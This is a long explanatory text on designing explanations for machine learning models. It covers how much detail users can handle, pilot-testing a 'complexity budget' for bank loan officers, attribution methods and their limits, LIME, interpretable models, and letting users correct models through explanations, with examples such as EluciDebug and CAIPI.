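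People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though these correlations came from exploratory analysis. Participants who used the additive model's curves answered more questions correctly than those who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort.

Neither study varied the amount of detail, so they can't show that a shorter display would have worked better. They do show that a job title doesn't prove someone can read an explanation. A bank that plans to give its credit analysts attribution charts could first ask a few of them what the numbers on the axis mean.

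### When people want more

Other studies seem to show the opposite. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between explanations with three features and with six. In the first study, which had 216 respondents, people preferred six for both targeted advertisements and refused loans. The second study had 960 respondents and covered only loan decisions. People again preferred six, except when a small loan was refused, where the difference was not significant.

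Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, had 280 people rate explanations of a credit model that mentioned one, two or three features. People judged the detail sufficient in about 35% of ratings for one feature, 50% for two and 60% for three. They found explanations with two features the easiest to understand, but this varied with the form of the explanation. Plain lists of reasons became easier to understand as features were added, while the most convoluted "even if" statements became harder.

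The results of these two studies conflict with those of the apartment and image studies less than they appear to. Six reasons are still not many, and nobody in these two studies had to use an explanation. Ramon and colleagues asked respondents what a fictional customer would prefer, which is even less direct evidence of what people do. Even within one group, the explanation people prefer can differ from the one that helps them most. Participants who rated image explanations for Ramaswamy's team most often chose 16 concepts, although 16 took longer to use than 8 and didn't help them predict the model's output any better.

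Users' preferences still matter. People who find an explanation too thin may distrust or ignore it, and *Incremental XAI* warns that oversimplified explanations erode trust. The 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues also supported fuller explanations. A designer therefore has to check for too little detail as well as too much.

### Setting a complexity budget

A *complexity budget* is the amount of explanation complexity that a designer allows for one action by one group of users. A pilot test can set it. For the loan officers who accept or override the bank's credit scores, the test might go like this:

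1. Choose a measure that matches the action. Here it is the share of wrong scores that officers override, along with the share of right scores that they override by mistake. Past loans can supply the cases, because the bank knows who repaid. A single outcome doesn't prove that a risk estimate was wrong, so the cases should include some with known faults, such as another person's missed payment.

2. Make several versions that show the same scores with different amounts of detail. Include one that is probably too thin, one that is probably too full, and one with the score alone. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) applies a similar standard to learned rules, which it counts as harmful if people do worse after studying them than after learning on their own.

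3. Mix ordinary cases with unusual ones and report them separately. Two bad apartments among twelve would have vanished in an overall average.

4. Try the versions on a handful of officers first. Ask them to say what each number means, and fix whatever they misread. A test of length is wasted if people can't read the chart.

5. Use the small trial to decide how many people the main test needs.

For the last step, a common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

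$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people per version, $\sigma$ is how much individuals vary and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. It gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If officers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the bank cares about a difference of 10, it needs about 64 officers per version. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues took a similar approach, using a small pilot to choose a sample that could detect a $50,000 difference in how far people deviated from the model.

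Few banks can spare 320 officers to test five versions. Each officer could instead use every version on different files, which takes fewer people, but using one version may affect how they work with the next. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the two coefficients began making first estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the formula. An officer who has used the full version may also remember it while working with the thin one, so the order of versions should vary between officers.

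Suppose the test produces these invented results:

| Factors shown | Wrong scores overridden | Right scores overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 30% | 12% |
| 2 | 41% | 11% |
| 5 | 55% | 10% |
| 10 | 56% | 11% |
| 20 | 38% | 16% |

Let $C(k)$ be the share of wrong scores that officers catch when they see $k$ factors. The budget is the smallest $k$ for which

$$C(k)\geq \max_j C(j)-\Delta$$

provided that officers don't also override many more right scores. With $\Delta$ at 10 points, the threshold is 46% and the budget is five factors. Ten factors would give officers twice as much to read for a gain of one point, which a test of this size couldn't distinguish from noise. The bank should then check the five-factor version on new officers and new files, because the winner among several versions often owes part of its lead to luck. If no version beats the score alone, a different form of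 explanation is worth trying before another length.

The bank's figure of five can't serve as a general rule. Showing people two coefficients helped them predict the apartment model's output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes, so how much detail people can handle may depend on the task even when the display, model and users stay the same. Counts also aren't comparable across types of explanation, because multiplying by a coefficient, spotting a concept in a picture and reading a curve take different work. An interface that does the arithmetic changes how much work is left for users.

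The budget can also change for the same person over time. *Incremental XAI* criticises COGAM and similar methods for optimising one explanation at a time, when people accumulate knowledge from one explanation to the next. An officer who has handled a thousand files may recognise the usual five factors quickly and have enough attention left for a sixth. A budget based on new recruits could therefore be too small for them a year later, and one based on veterans could overwhelm new recruits.

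## Choosing what to leave out

A budget of five factors limits the length of the bank's explanation but doesn't determine its content. The bank could shorten the explanation of its 300-input credit model in two ways. It could train a small decision tree to imitate the model and show officers the tree, which would make the explanation less sound. Or it could describe the model itself but cover only five of the inputs, which would make the explanation less complete.

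These cuts mislead people in different ways. An officer may learn a rule from the tree that the network doesn't follow. The officer learns nothing false from the five inputs, but may assume that the other 295 hardly matter. Which mistake does more harm depends on how the person uses the explanation. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a scientist who uses a model to look for protein interactions. The scientist can use knowledge of the field to weed out false leads, but won't notice when the explanation omits a real one. A refused loan applicant may spend money acting on a false lead.

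### A music recommender with four kinds of explanation

Commercial recommenders have tended to keep explanations simple. In 2013, the music service Pandora used a single sentence to explain why it chose a song. That year, Kulesza and colleagues tested fuller explanations on 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science.

The study's recommender worked in two stages. Each participant named five artists, and the program searched the records of about 200,000 Last.fm users for the 15 whose listening best matched the list. It then picked 20 more artists whom those listeners often played. In the second stage, 100 decision trees voted on 500 songs by these artists, using features (input variables) such as tempo, loudness and danceability. The participant heard up to eight of the songs that won most clearly.

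The explanations came on paper. Everyone received a full list of the features, and the four groups differed in the rest:

| Soundness and completeness | Why this song | Similar listeners shown | Program's confidence | Flowchart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
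| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A one-feature tree trained to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the program had chosen it. To score each person's mental model, the researchers subtracted incorrect statements from correct ones, including answers to a final questionnaire, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

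In a study of a program that selects songs, people given the fullest explanations earned three of the top four scores (the highest was 8.4), and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the program chose songs. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best.

Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. The two groups with high completeness correctly named an average of 5.5 features, against 4.3 in the other groups, and wrongly named 4.6, against 6.3. The group with high soundness but low completeness had some of the worst mental models. People who saw the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail over twice as often as the others (7.0 times against 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the complicated song sheets drew attention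 away from everything else. In support, they report that people in the high-soundness groups looked at the flowchart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But one of the high-soundness groups had no flowchart to look at, so this gap may be weak evidence.

The researchers also compared what people thought they gained from the explanations with how demanding and frustrating they found them. They asked whether the time would be worth it if the recommendations improved, and whether people would spend as long learning about other recommenders. They then subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from these ratings. People with complete but unsound explanations scored highest, more than three times as high as either of the groups with less complete ones. The group with the fullest explanations came second. People apparently found extra material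 worthwhile when it helped them see how the whole system worked. This fits the attention investment model, a theory that people weigh the effort of reading against what they expect to get from it.

Participants trusted the fullest explanations most. The complete but unsound explanations received the three lowest trust ratings. One participant in that group complained, "It says loudness again," and couldn't see why the program ignored energy. However, people could not tell what kind of fault an explanation had. On a 21-point scale, their ratings of soundness and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average, and the group with unsound explanations rated them slightly more sound than complete. If users say an explanation "leaves things out," designers should therefore also check whether it is false.

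Every participant at some point assumed the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One had read the list of features several times and still asked whether the computer used lyrics. The list was complete, but people did not treat it that way. A line saying "the program uses nothing else" might have helped.

These results are modest evidence against the rule that the simplest explanation is best. Each group had four people, except the medium group, which had five, so one or two unusually attentive people could have produced much of the pattern. The scoring also favoured fuller explanations, since people with more sheets had more true statements to repeat. A researcher sat with each participant and asked about every song, so the study is weak evidence about people who would normally skip an explanation. The song sheets listed seven features, far fewer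 than the bank's 300 inputs.

Later research has not settled how sound an explanation needs to be. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, without testing intermediate degrees of correctness. It also notes that on some datasets people understood less from more correct explanations, possibly because those were more complex. That would fit the trouble people had with the real decision trees.

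Kulesza and colleagues recommend giving up soundness before completeness if users find the full account too much effort. That may suit a music recommender, where a false reason does a listener very little harm. It is poor advice for a bank, because an officer who learns a false rule may apply it to many later files.

### Three reasons for yes when the answer is no

An explanation can be entirely sound and still point to the wrong answer, as happened with the 190 weak words in the email sorter, but the fix can be quite short.

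Suppose a model adds up 100 features and approves an application if the total is above zero. For one applicant, a long-held job adds 2.0, savings add 1.5 and a good payment record adds 1.0. Each of the other 97 features subtracts 0.05:

$$2.0+1.5+1.0-97\times 0.05=4.5-4.85=-0.35$$

If the model rejects an application but the three largest contributions all favor approval, an officer who sees only those three might reasonably conclude that the model has made a mistake.

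A longer list hardly helps. The ten largest contributions add up to 4.15 and the 50 largest to 2.15. The running total doesn't fall below zero until the list includes 94 of the 100 features, which is more than any sensible complexity budget would allow.

The explanation needs to include the combined weight of what it omits. If the small features fall into natural groups, a better summary could look like this:

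| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Long-held job | +2.00 |
| Savings | +1.50 |
| Payment record | +1.00 |
| 40 small features of recent spending | −2.00 |
| 57 small features of past borrowing | −2.85 |
| **Total (approval needs more than 0)** | **−0.35** |

This explanation has five factors, which add up to the decision. The officer can now see that the refusal came from many small deductions and can ask whether they are reasonable. For example, the 57 borrowing features may all reflect the same old loan, in which case the model has counted that loan 57 times.

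The total also shows how close the decision was. Removing any eight of the small deductions would raise the total to +0.05 and turn the refusal into an approval. A short explanation does not show this by itself. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that explanation methods can produce simple explanations even for cases that people find hard to label, so a reader who takes a simple explanation as a sign of an easy case could be badly wrong.

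A group whose members add 3 and subtract 3 has a total of zero, so it would look irrelevant. Showing the positive and negative parts separately avoids this.

Some indirect evidence supports showing people both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of explaining a language model's answers, and for some participants a two-sided format labelled E+/− gave the best accuracy with the least false trust. Those explanations were about answers to questions, so the finding may not carry over to a table of numbers, but a bank could easily include such a table in its pilot test.

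### What a contribution cannot tell you

The 100-feature model only adds up contributions, so they also show the effect of a change. For example, removing a deduction of 0.05 raises the total by exactly 0.05. Feature attributions for a neural network can be laid out the same way, but removing one of the listed features may not change the output by the amount shown.

Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output over the training data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have both properties.

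Suppose a model rates applicants on savings alone, the average rating is 50 and one applicant gets 60. Savings must get a score of +10, because the scores have to account for the whole difference from the average. But the applicant can't tell from this score whether saving a little more would raise the rating, lower it or leave it unchanged. That depends on how the rating changes with savings near the applicant's current level.

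The proof extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, it constructs a model that has both, by adjusting what the model does far from the applicant. Suppose a user must judge from the score whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let $p_{\text{up}}$ be the user's chance of being right in the worst case where the output rises, and $p_{\text{down}}$ the same for the worst case where it falls. Then

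$$p_{\text{up}}+p_{\text{down}}\leq 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem applies to neural networks but not to linear models, because it requires a class of models flexible enough to include the awkward cases. It is also a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including simple gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

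Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues drew the conclusion that the theorem rules out. They treated near-zero Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In the savings example, a score of zero would mean only that the applicant's rating equals the average.

As with the X-ray watermark, rerunning the model is the dependable test. Testing one proposed change, such as paying £2,000 off a card, takes a single run, but ruling out every possible effect takes many more. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features that change together.

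A table of contributions can help an officer see how the network's output breaks down relative to the average. If the officer wants to tell the applicant what to change, the bank needs to run the model on that change.

### Describing a simpler model

LIME takes the other route and describes a simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one output of any classifier by fitting a small, readable model to the classifier's behaviour near that case. It chooses the explanation

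$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the case, for example an email, and $f$ is the classifier. $G$ is the family of readable models to choose from, usually weighted sums of a few words, and $g$ is one of them. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ near the email, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The method selects the $g$ that minimizes $\mathcal{L} + \Omega$.

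To measure the local error, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. The error is

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ records which of the original words it still contains. The bracket is the difference between the classifier's output and the readable model's. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so $\pi_x$ gives a copy less weight the more it differs from the original. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly that weight fades, and so what counts as "near".

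For text, the penalty $\Omega(g)$ limits the explanation's length. It is zero for explanations of at most $K$ words and infinite for longer ones. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard approximate method and then fits their weights.

A designer would use $K$ to limit an explanation's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, but they used fixed values, ten in their simulations and six in one of their studies with people. The formula does not reward using fewer than $K$ words, so a high limit tends to produce a list of $K$ words.

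LIME sacrifices some soundness and some completeness, because its weighted sum only approximates the model and omits all but $K$ words. Even the best available approximation can match the model poorly. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how well the explanation matches the classifier and show this to the user. A bank should show users this estimate, or withhold the explanation when the match is poor.

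In the main test of faithfulness, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that mattered, but the test restricted the classifiers to at most ten features per case and let LIME list ten. It therefore shows that LIME can find the right features, but not how well it does when it has to omit some. *LIMEtree* (2020), a variant that fits small decision trees, examines this more directly by comparing how closely the tree matches the model at different depths. A designer can use this comparison to decide whether another level of the tree is worth reading.

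Even a rough local explanation can be enough if the user needs to spot one bad cue. Ribeiro's team deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the image patches LIME had picked out. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some students might have worked it out just by looking again. The classifier also had one obvious fault, and a model that misuses many weak cues would be harder to catch this way.

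### A simpler stand-in must be wrong somewhere

Even an improved version of LIME could not make a much simpler stand-in match a complex model everywhere. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a model exactly. A stand-in with a shorter program than that must differ from the model on at least one input. If it agreed on every input, its program would reproduce the model exactly, and the model's shortest program would not be the shortest.

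This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition. The difference might be tiny or arise only for an applicant who will never exist. The argument also applies only to stand-ins that give an answer for every input, so it doesn't cover a list of five contributions.

Rao also claims much larger errors, and some of these claims are false as stated. One is that, for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that stores the correct answers for three-quarters of the inputs and answers "no" for the rest is short enough for the theorem to apply, and it would typically be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. The proof fails because the number of possible explanations grows faster than each one's chance of fitting shrinks.

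Another claim is that explanations of a given length must have at least a certain error for every function whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. A constant function belongs to this class, but a one-line program reproduces it exactly, so the claim is false as stated. It may still be true that *some* functions in the class are this hard to explain.

The difference between some error and non-negligible error matters for policy, because Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The elementary argument shows only that there will be some error. For a model that outputs a probability, the general lower bound on error behind Rao's conclusion is zero, because two different probabilities can be arbitrarily close. Whether the error is negligible has to be measured for each model and use.

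Designers can choose where a stand-in for the network is accurate. An explanation of one refusal needs to match the network for similar applicants, and can be wrong about everyone else. If the bank uses one tree for all applicants, the tree could match the network 97% of the time on average and still be wrong about most people near the 20% cut-off, so the bank should check that region separately. It should also compare accuracy across groups of applicants, because an explanation may be accurate for most people and poor for one minority. Subhash and colleagues recommend this comparison with a property they call homogeneity.

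### Using the simpler model instead

The bank could avoid the mismatch by letting the small tree make the decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this approach and warns that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model. It says most people never try to build a readable one.

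A readable model costs no accuracy when the data don't contain enough information to favour a more complicated one. Many different models may then do about equally well, and researchers call such a collection a *Rashomon set*. If $f^*$ is the most accurate model available, the set contains every model $g$ for which

$$\text{error}(g)\leq \text{error}(f^*)+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a loss of accuracy too small to matter. A large set has a better chance of containing a model that people can read, but there is no guarantee.

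The bank can find out by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same past applicants. Suppose that out of 10,000, the network misjudges 1,200 and an additive model with 15 curves misjudges 1,210. If exactly one of the two models is wrong about 400 of the applicants, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of around 20, so a gap of ten is no reason to prefer the network. The bank should still look at who those 400 people are before choosing, because the two models treat them differently.

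A model with a lower test score can still be the better model. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One used every word, including people's names and fragments of message headers. For the other, the researchers removed many words that would be useless outside that collection of posts. The first was more accurate on posts from the same collection (94.0% to 88.6%), but the second was more accurate on websites from outside it (69.0% to 57.3%).

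*Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, however, reports a trade-off between a model's performance and the simplicity of its explanations. Even a type of model considered readable can have too many parts to read, as the email sorter did. The bank would have to limit the additive model to a manageable number of curves and then measure its accuracy.

Nobody knows of a readable model that can match a large language model. Readable models do best with a modest number of input columns that have clear meanings, such as income and missed payments. In text, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and a model that only counts words loses most of that meaning. A language model also handles a very wide range of tasks, and any set of rules that matched it on all of them would probably be too long to read. This is unproven, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program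 that would do the job. Naming a model's parts does not make it small enough to read either. Basu and colleagues' medical model, for example, has 33,732 concepts.

If a bank uses a language model only to sort complaints into five folders, a simpler replacement has to match it on that task alone. The bank could test a simple word-count sorter on a few thousand old complaints. If the sorter files them about as accurately as the language model, the bank can use it instead and no longer needs to explain the language model for that job.

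## Letting users correct a model through its explanation

Another advantage of a word-count sorter over a language model is that users can correct it themselves. Suppose the bank's sorter puts a complaint about a frozen account into the card-fraud folder because the customer wrote "stolen". A clerk could move the complaint, but the sorter might not learn from this that it gave "stolen" too much weight. If the explanation showed that weight and let the clerk lower it on the same screen, the clerk could fix the cause directly.

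The program explains a prediction to the user, who corrects the program by editing the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) call this approach *explanatory debugging*. They set out principles for it and tested them with EluciDebug, their email sorter for people who don't program.

### Why the explanation should be the control

Kulesza and colleagues draw on their 2013 study of a music recommender for the principles that explanations should be sound, as complete as possible and not overwhelming. Their other principles are about correction. Users should be able to act on the explanation, undo any change and see the effect of each change, however small. The program should also honour their feedback every time. The group cites a study of learning thermostats, which found that people are less willing to keep giving feedback to a system that appears to ignore it.

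Complete explanations are usually long. EluciDebug keeps its explanation both complete and short by using a small model. Its sorter starts with only the ten words that best separate the two topics, so a ten-word list includes every word the sorter uses. Users can then add or remove words.

If the explanation and the controls are separate, a user who spots a problem still has to find the control that fixes it. In EluciDebug, the bars that show how strongly each word points to a topic are also the sliders for adjusting that strength. Users can therefore see from the explanation what kinds of correction are possible. For example, they can make "goalie" count for more, but they can't tell the sorter to ignore jokes.

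### How dragging a bar changes the sorter

Each word has one bar per topic. The bar's height reflects the probability of word $n$ in topic $c$, which the sorter calculates as

$$\Pr(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is how often the word occurs in the messages already filed under the topic. $p_{nc}$ is a number of pretend occurrences, which programmers normally set to 1. Without it, a word that had never appeared in a hockey message would have zero probability under that topic, and a single use of it in a new message would rule out hockey. EluciDebug lets the user change this number by dragging a bar. Dragging it up raises $p_{nc}$, as if the word had turned up in more messages on that topic.

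Suppose the sorter uses ten words, has counted 90 occurrences of them in each topic, and starts with every $p$ at 1. "Goalie" has occurred four times in hockey and never in baseball. Its probabilities are

$$\frac{1+4}{10+90}=0.05\quad\text{(hockey)}\qquad\frac{1+0}{10+90}=0.01\quad\text{(baseball)}$$

so one "goalie" multiplies the odds of hockey by 5. If the user drags the hockey bar up until its $p$ is 6, the hockey probability becomes

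$$\frac{6+4}{15+90}=\frac{10}{105}\approx 0.095$$

and one "goalie" now multiplies the odds by about 9.5.

The drag also lowers the hockey probability of each of the other nine words by about 5%, because the bottom of the fraction grew from 100 to 105. If a message contains one "goalie" and five other listed words, its odds of being about hockey still rise by about half. But if it contains 20 other listed words, the small losses outweigh the gain and the odds fall by more than a quarter. Even in a model this simple, users can't easily foresee everything an edit will do, so EluciDebug marks every rise or fall in confidence with an arrow and puts a grey background behind messages whose predicted topic has just flipped. It also has unlimited undo.

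A user's correction can weaken as the sorter learns, even if the user never withdraws it. If the user files more messages and all the counts double, a fixed $p$ of 6 would give "goalie" a hockey probability of only 14/195, or about 0.072. EluciDebug prevents this by scaling the pretend occurrences up with the real ones, which keeps the probability at 20/210, still about 0.095.

### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

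To test the approach, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the sorter as accurate as possible. It had learned from only five messages on each topic, and another 1,185 were still unsorted. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word bars, in which they could only file messages.

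| Average result | Explanations and word editing | Filing messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 gain per action, in percentage points | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 with all words, calculated afterwards | 0.87 | 0.94 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the sorter finds. People who could edit words built better sorters, with about twice the gain per action. On average, they removed 7.4 of the ten words the sorter had initially chosen and added 34.5 others. The average list had about 36 words by the end, but the researchers found no evidence that this group felt more burdened than the other.

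The EluciDebug group's mental-model scores were 52% higher, but the test may have favoured that group. People had to explain how a sorter trained on three short messages would file 12 new ones, and only the EluciDebug group received a chart of the important words. Most of the gain came from words that the chart displayed but nobody would guess from the topic. Neither group learned much about the other half of the calculation, which is how full each folder already is. The EluciDebug group scored 1.8 out of 8 on that half.

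The last row of the table seems to reverse the result. During the trial, the sorters used only a short list of words. Afterwards, the researchers retrained each person's sorter on every word in the messages they had filed, ignoring any word edits. The group that could only file messages rose from 0.77 to 0.94, while the EluciDebug group rose only from 0.85 to 0.87.

This comparison shows the drawback of using a small, editable set of features (here, input variables). Someone who files 182 messages supplies evidence about every word in them, and a ten-word sorter ignores nearly all of it. An earlier check had found no benefit from going beyond ten words, but it stopped at 50. The comparison doesn't show that filing messages works better than editing words, because the filing group's sorters were trained on 182 messages and the others on 47. After equal numbers of actions, the filing group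 was never ahead.

A short list therefore suits a sorter with few examples, such as one for a new type of complaint. Once the bank has hundreds of filed complaints, it should probably let the sorter use all the words, though the bars would then cover only part of the model. The interface should also keep reminding people to file messages. Three people in the EluciDebug group filed none, while everyone in the other group filed at least 56.

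A more recent system also uses the same medium for explaining and correcting. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system physical activities by acting them out and describing them. The system explained what it had learned with narrated demonstrations of its own, and people corrected it in the same way. These corrections, usually made in a single round, increased the programs' coverage by 16.7% on average. Although 18 of the 20 people found correcting the system easy, the 6.9% gain in correctness was not statistically significant.

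### When an edit has nowhere to go

EluciDebug can apply a user's edit exactly, because its bars are drawn from the model's own numbers. If the explanation is a simpler model that approximates a neural network, an edit to it is harder to transfer to the network because, as Weld and Bansal warn, many different networks could have the same approximation.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have recently moved house, and two different networks treat a missed payment like this:

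| | Risk added if the applicant has recently moved | Risk added if not | Effect shown by the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Network B | 12 points | 0 points | 6 points |

The stand-in leaves out house moves and shows only the average effect of a missed payment, so it looks the same for both networks. Suppose a credit analyst thinks 6 points is too harsh and changes it to 3. Network B could match the new average by adding 6 points for people who have moved and none for the rest, or by adding 3 for everybody. For an applicant who has recently moved, a missed payment would add twice as many points under the first version. The analyst didn't choose between the two versions because the stand-in didn't show that both were possible.

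Weld and Bansal expect solutions for particular kinds of model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods researchers have tried, which include changing the training data, adding a penalty or a constraint to the training, and overriding the model's outputs without changing the model. An override takes effect immediately, so if the analyst writes a rule that ignores disputed payments, the bank can apply it that afternoon. But the network's fault remains in every case the rule doesn't cover, and someone has to check that new rules don't contradict old ones. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles of explanatory debugging.

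### Turning a correction into training data

*Explanatory interactive learning* changes what the model learns from. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built a version called CAIPI that works with many kinds of classifier. It repeats five steps:

1. Choose a case that should teach the model a lot, such as one it is unsure about.
2. Show the user the model's prediction and a LIME explanation of it.
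3. If the prediction is wrong, ask for the right label. If it is right but the explanation is wrong, ask the user to mark the parts that shouldn't matter.
4. Make several copies of the case with a marked part altered, and give them all the same label.
5. Add the copies to the training data and retrain.

A user can correct the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. When the explanation highlights snow in a correctly labelled picture, the user marks the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes copies of the picture, all labelled "wolf", in which other pixels replace the snow. If the user marks three patches and CAIPI makes five copies for each, one correction adds 15 pictures. Snow is a poor guide to the label in these pictures, so training on them should make the model rely on it less.

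To test how much such corrections could help, Teso and Kersting added a small patch to a corner of each picture in a set of clothing pictures. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it to about 85%. However, the corrections came from a program that knew where every patch was, and it corrected tens of thousands of pictures. Real users would not do that much work, and they would make mistakes.

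Correcting explanations may also fail to change the model. In another simulation, every picture that satisfied one rule also satisfied a second, so the labels couldn't show which rule was right. A simulated user corrected explanations to favour one of them. A classifier that tends to rely on a few strong features moved clearly towards the chosen rule. Another, which spreads its weight over many features, hardly changed, because it could fit all the new examples and still use both rules. Checking whether a correction worked requires looking at new explanations after retraining and testing the model on cases where the two rules give different answers.

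Fresh explanations can help people notice such a failure. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a picture classifier's predictions, which were identical in all three conditions. Without explanations, 65% of the students believed the classifier had learned to classify correctly. When the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, 77% believed it, compared with 29% when they never did.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to look at explanations of ten predictions and name words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which did better on text from another source after each of three rounds. Deletion works for a stray name in a message header, but it is too crude for a word like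 "stolen", which is useful in some complaints and misleading in others.

Correcting a model one prediction at a time is also slow. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that explanations of single predictions take a lot of effort, while explanations of the whole model can hide subtle faults. Most of the 15 studies they reviewed were about classifying text, and only two used pretrained language models, so the studies offer little guidance on correcting today's large language models.

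People seem able to give this kind of feedback carefully. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to review boxes that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face in a blurred photograph. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move each box. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether the classifier's mistakes came early or late. But the classifier was fictitious, so the study couldn't test whether the corrections would improve a model. Finding a face also takes no special knowledge, so marking the irrelevant part of an X-ray would be a harder test.

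### Overruling a concept

A *concept bottleneck model* has a place for corrections built in. It first estimates how likely it is that each of several named concepts is present, and then uses only those estimates to choose a label:

$$\hat{c}_k=g_k(x),\qquad \hat{y}=h(\hat{c}_1,\ldots,\hat{c}_m)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g_k$ is the detector for concept $k$, and $h$ is the part that picks the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a detector that wrongly detects dots on unmarked skin. The user changes the estimate for dots from 1 to 0, and the model recalculates the label. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labels a picture "barbershop" because it has detected a barbershop sign that isn't there. Setting that one concept to zero corrects the label.

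This kind of correction changes the output immediately but not the model's weights, so somebody has to overrule the model again the next time it detects a sign that isn't there. That may be fine for a doctor who only wants a second opinion on the current patient, but an engineer who wants to stop the error from recurring has to use the correction as training data.

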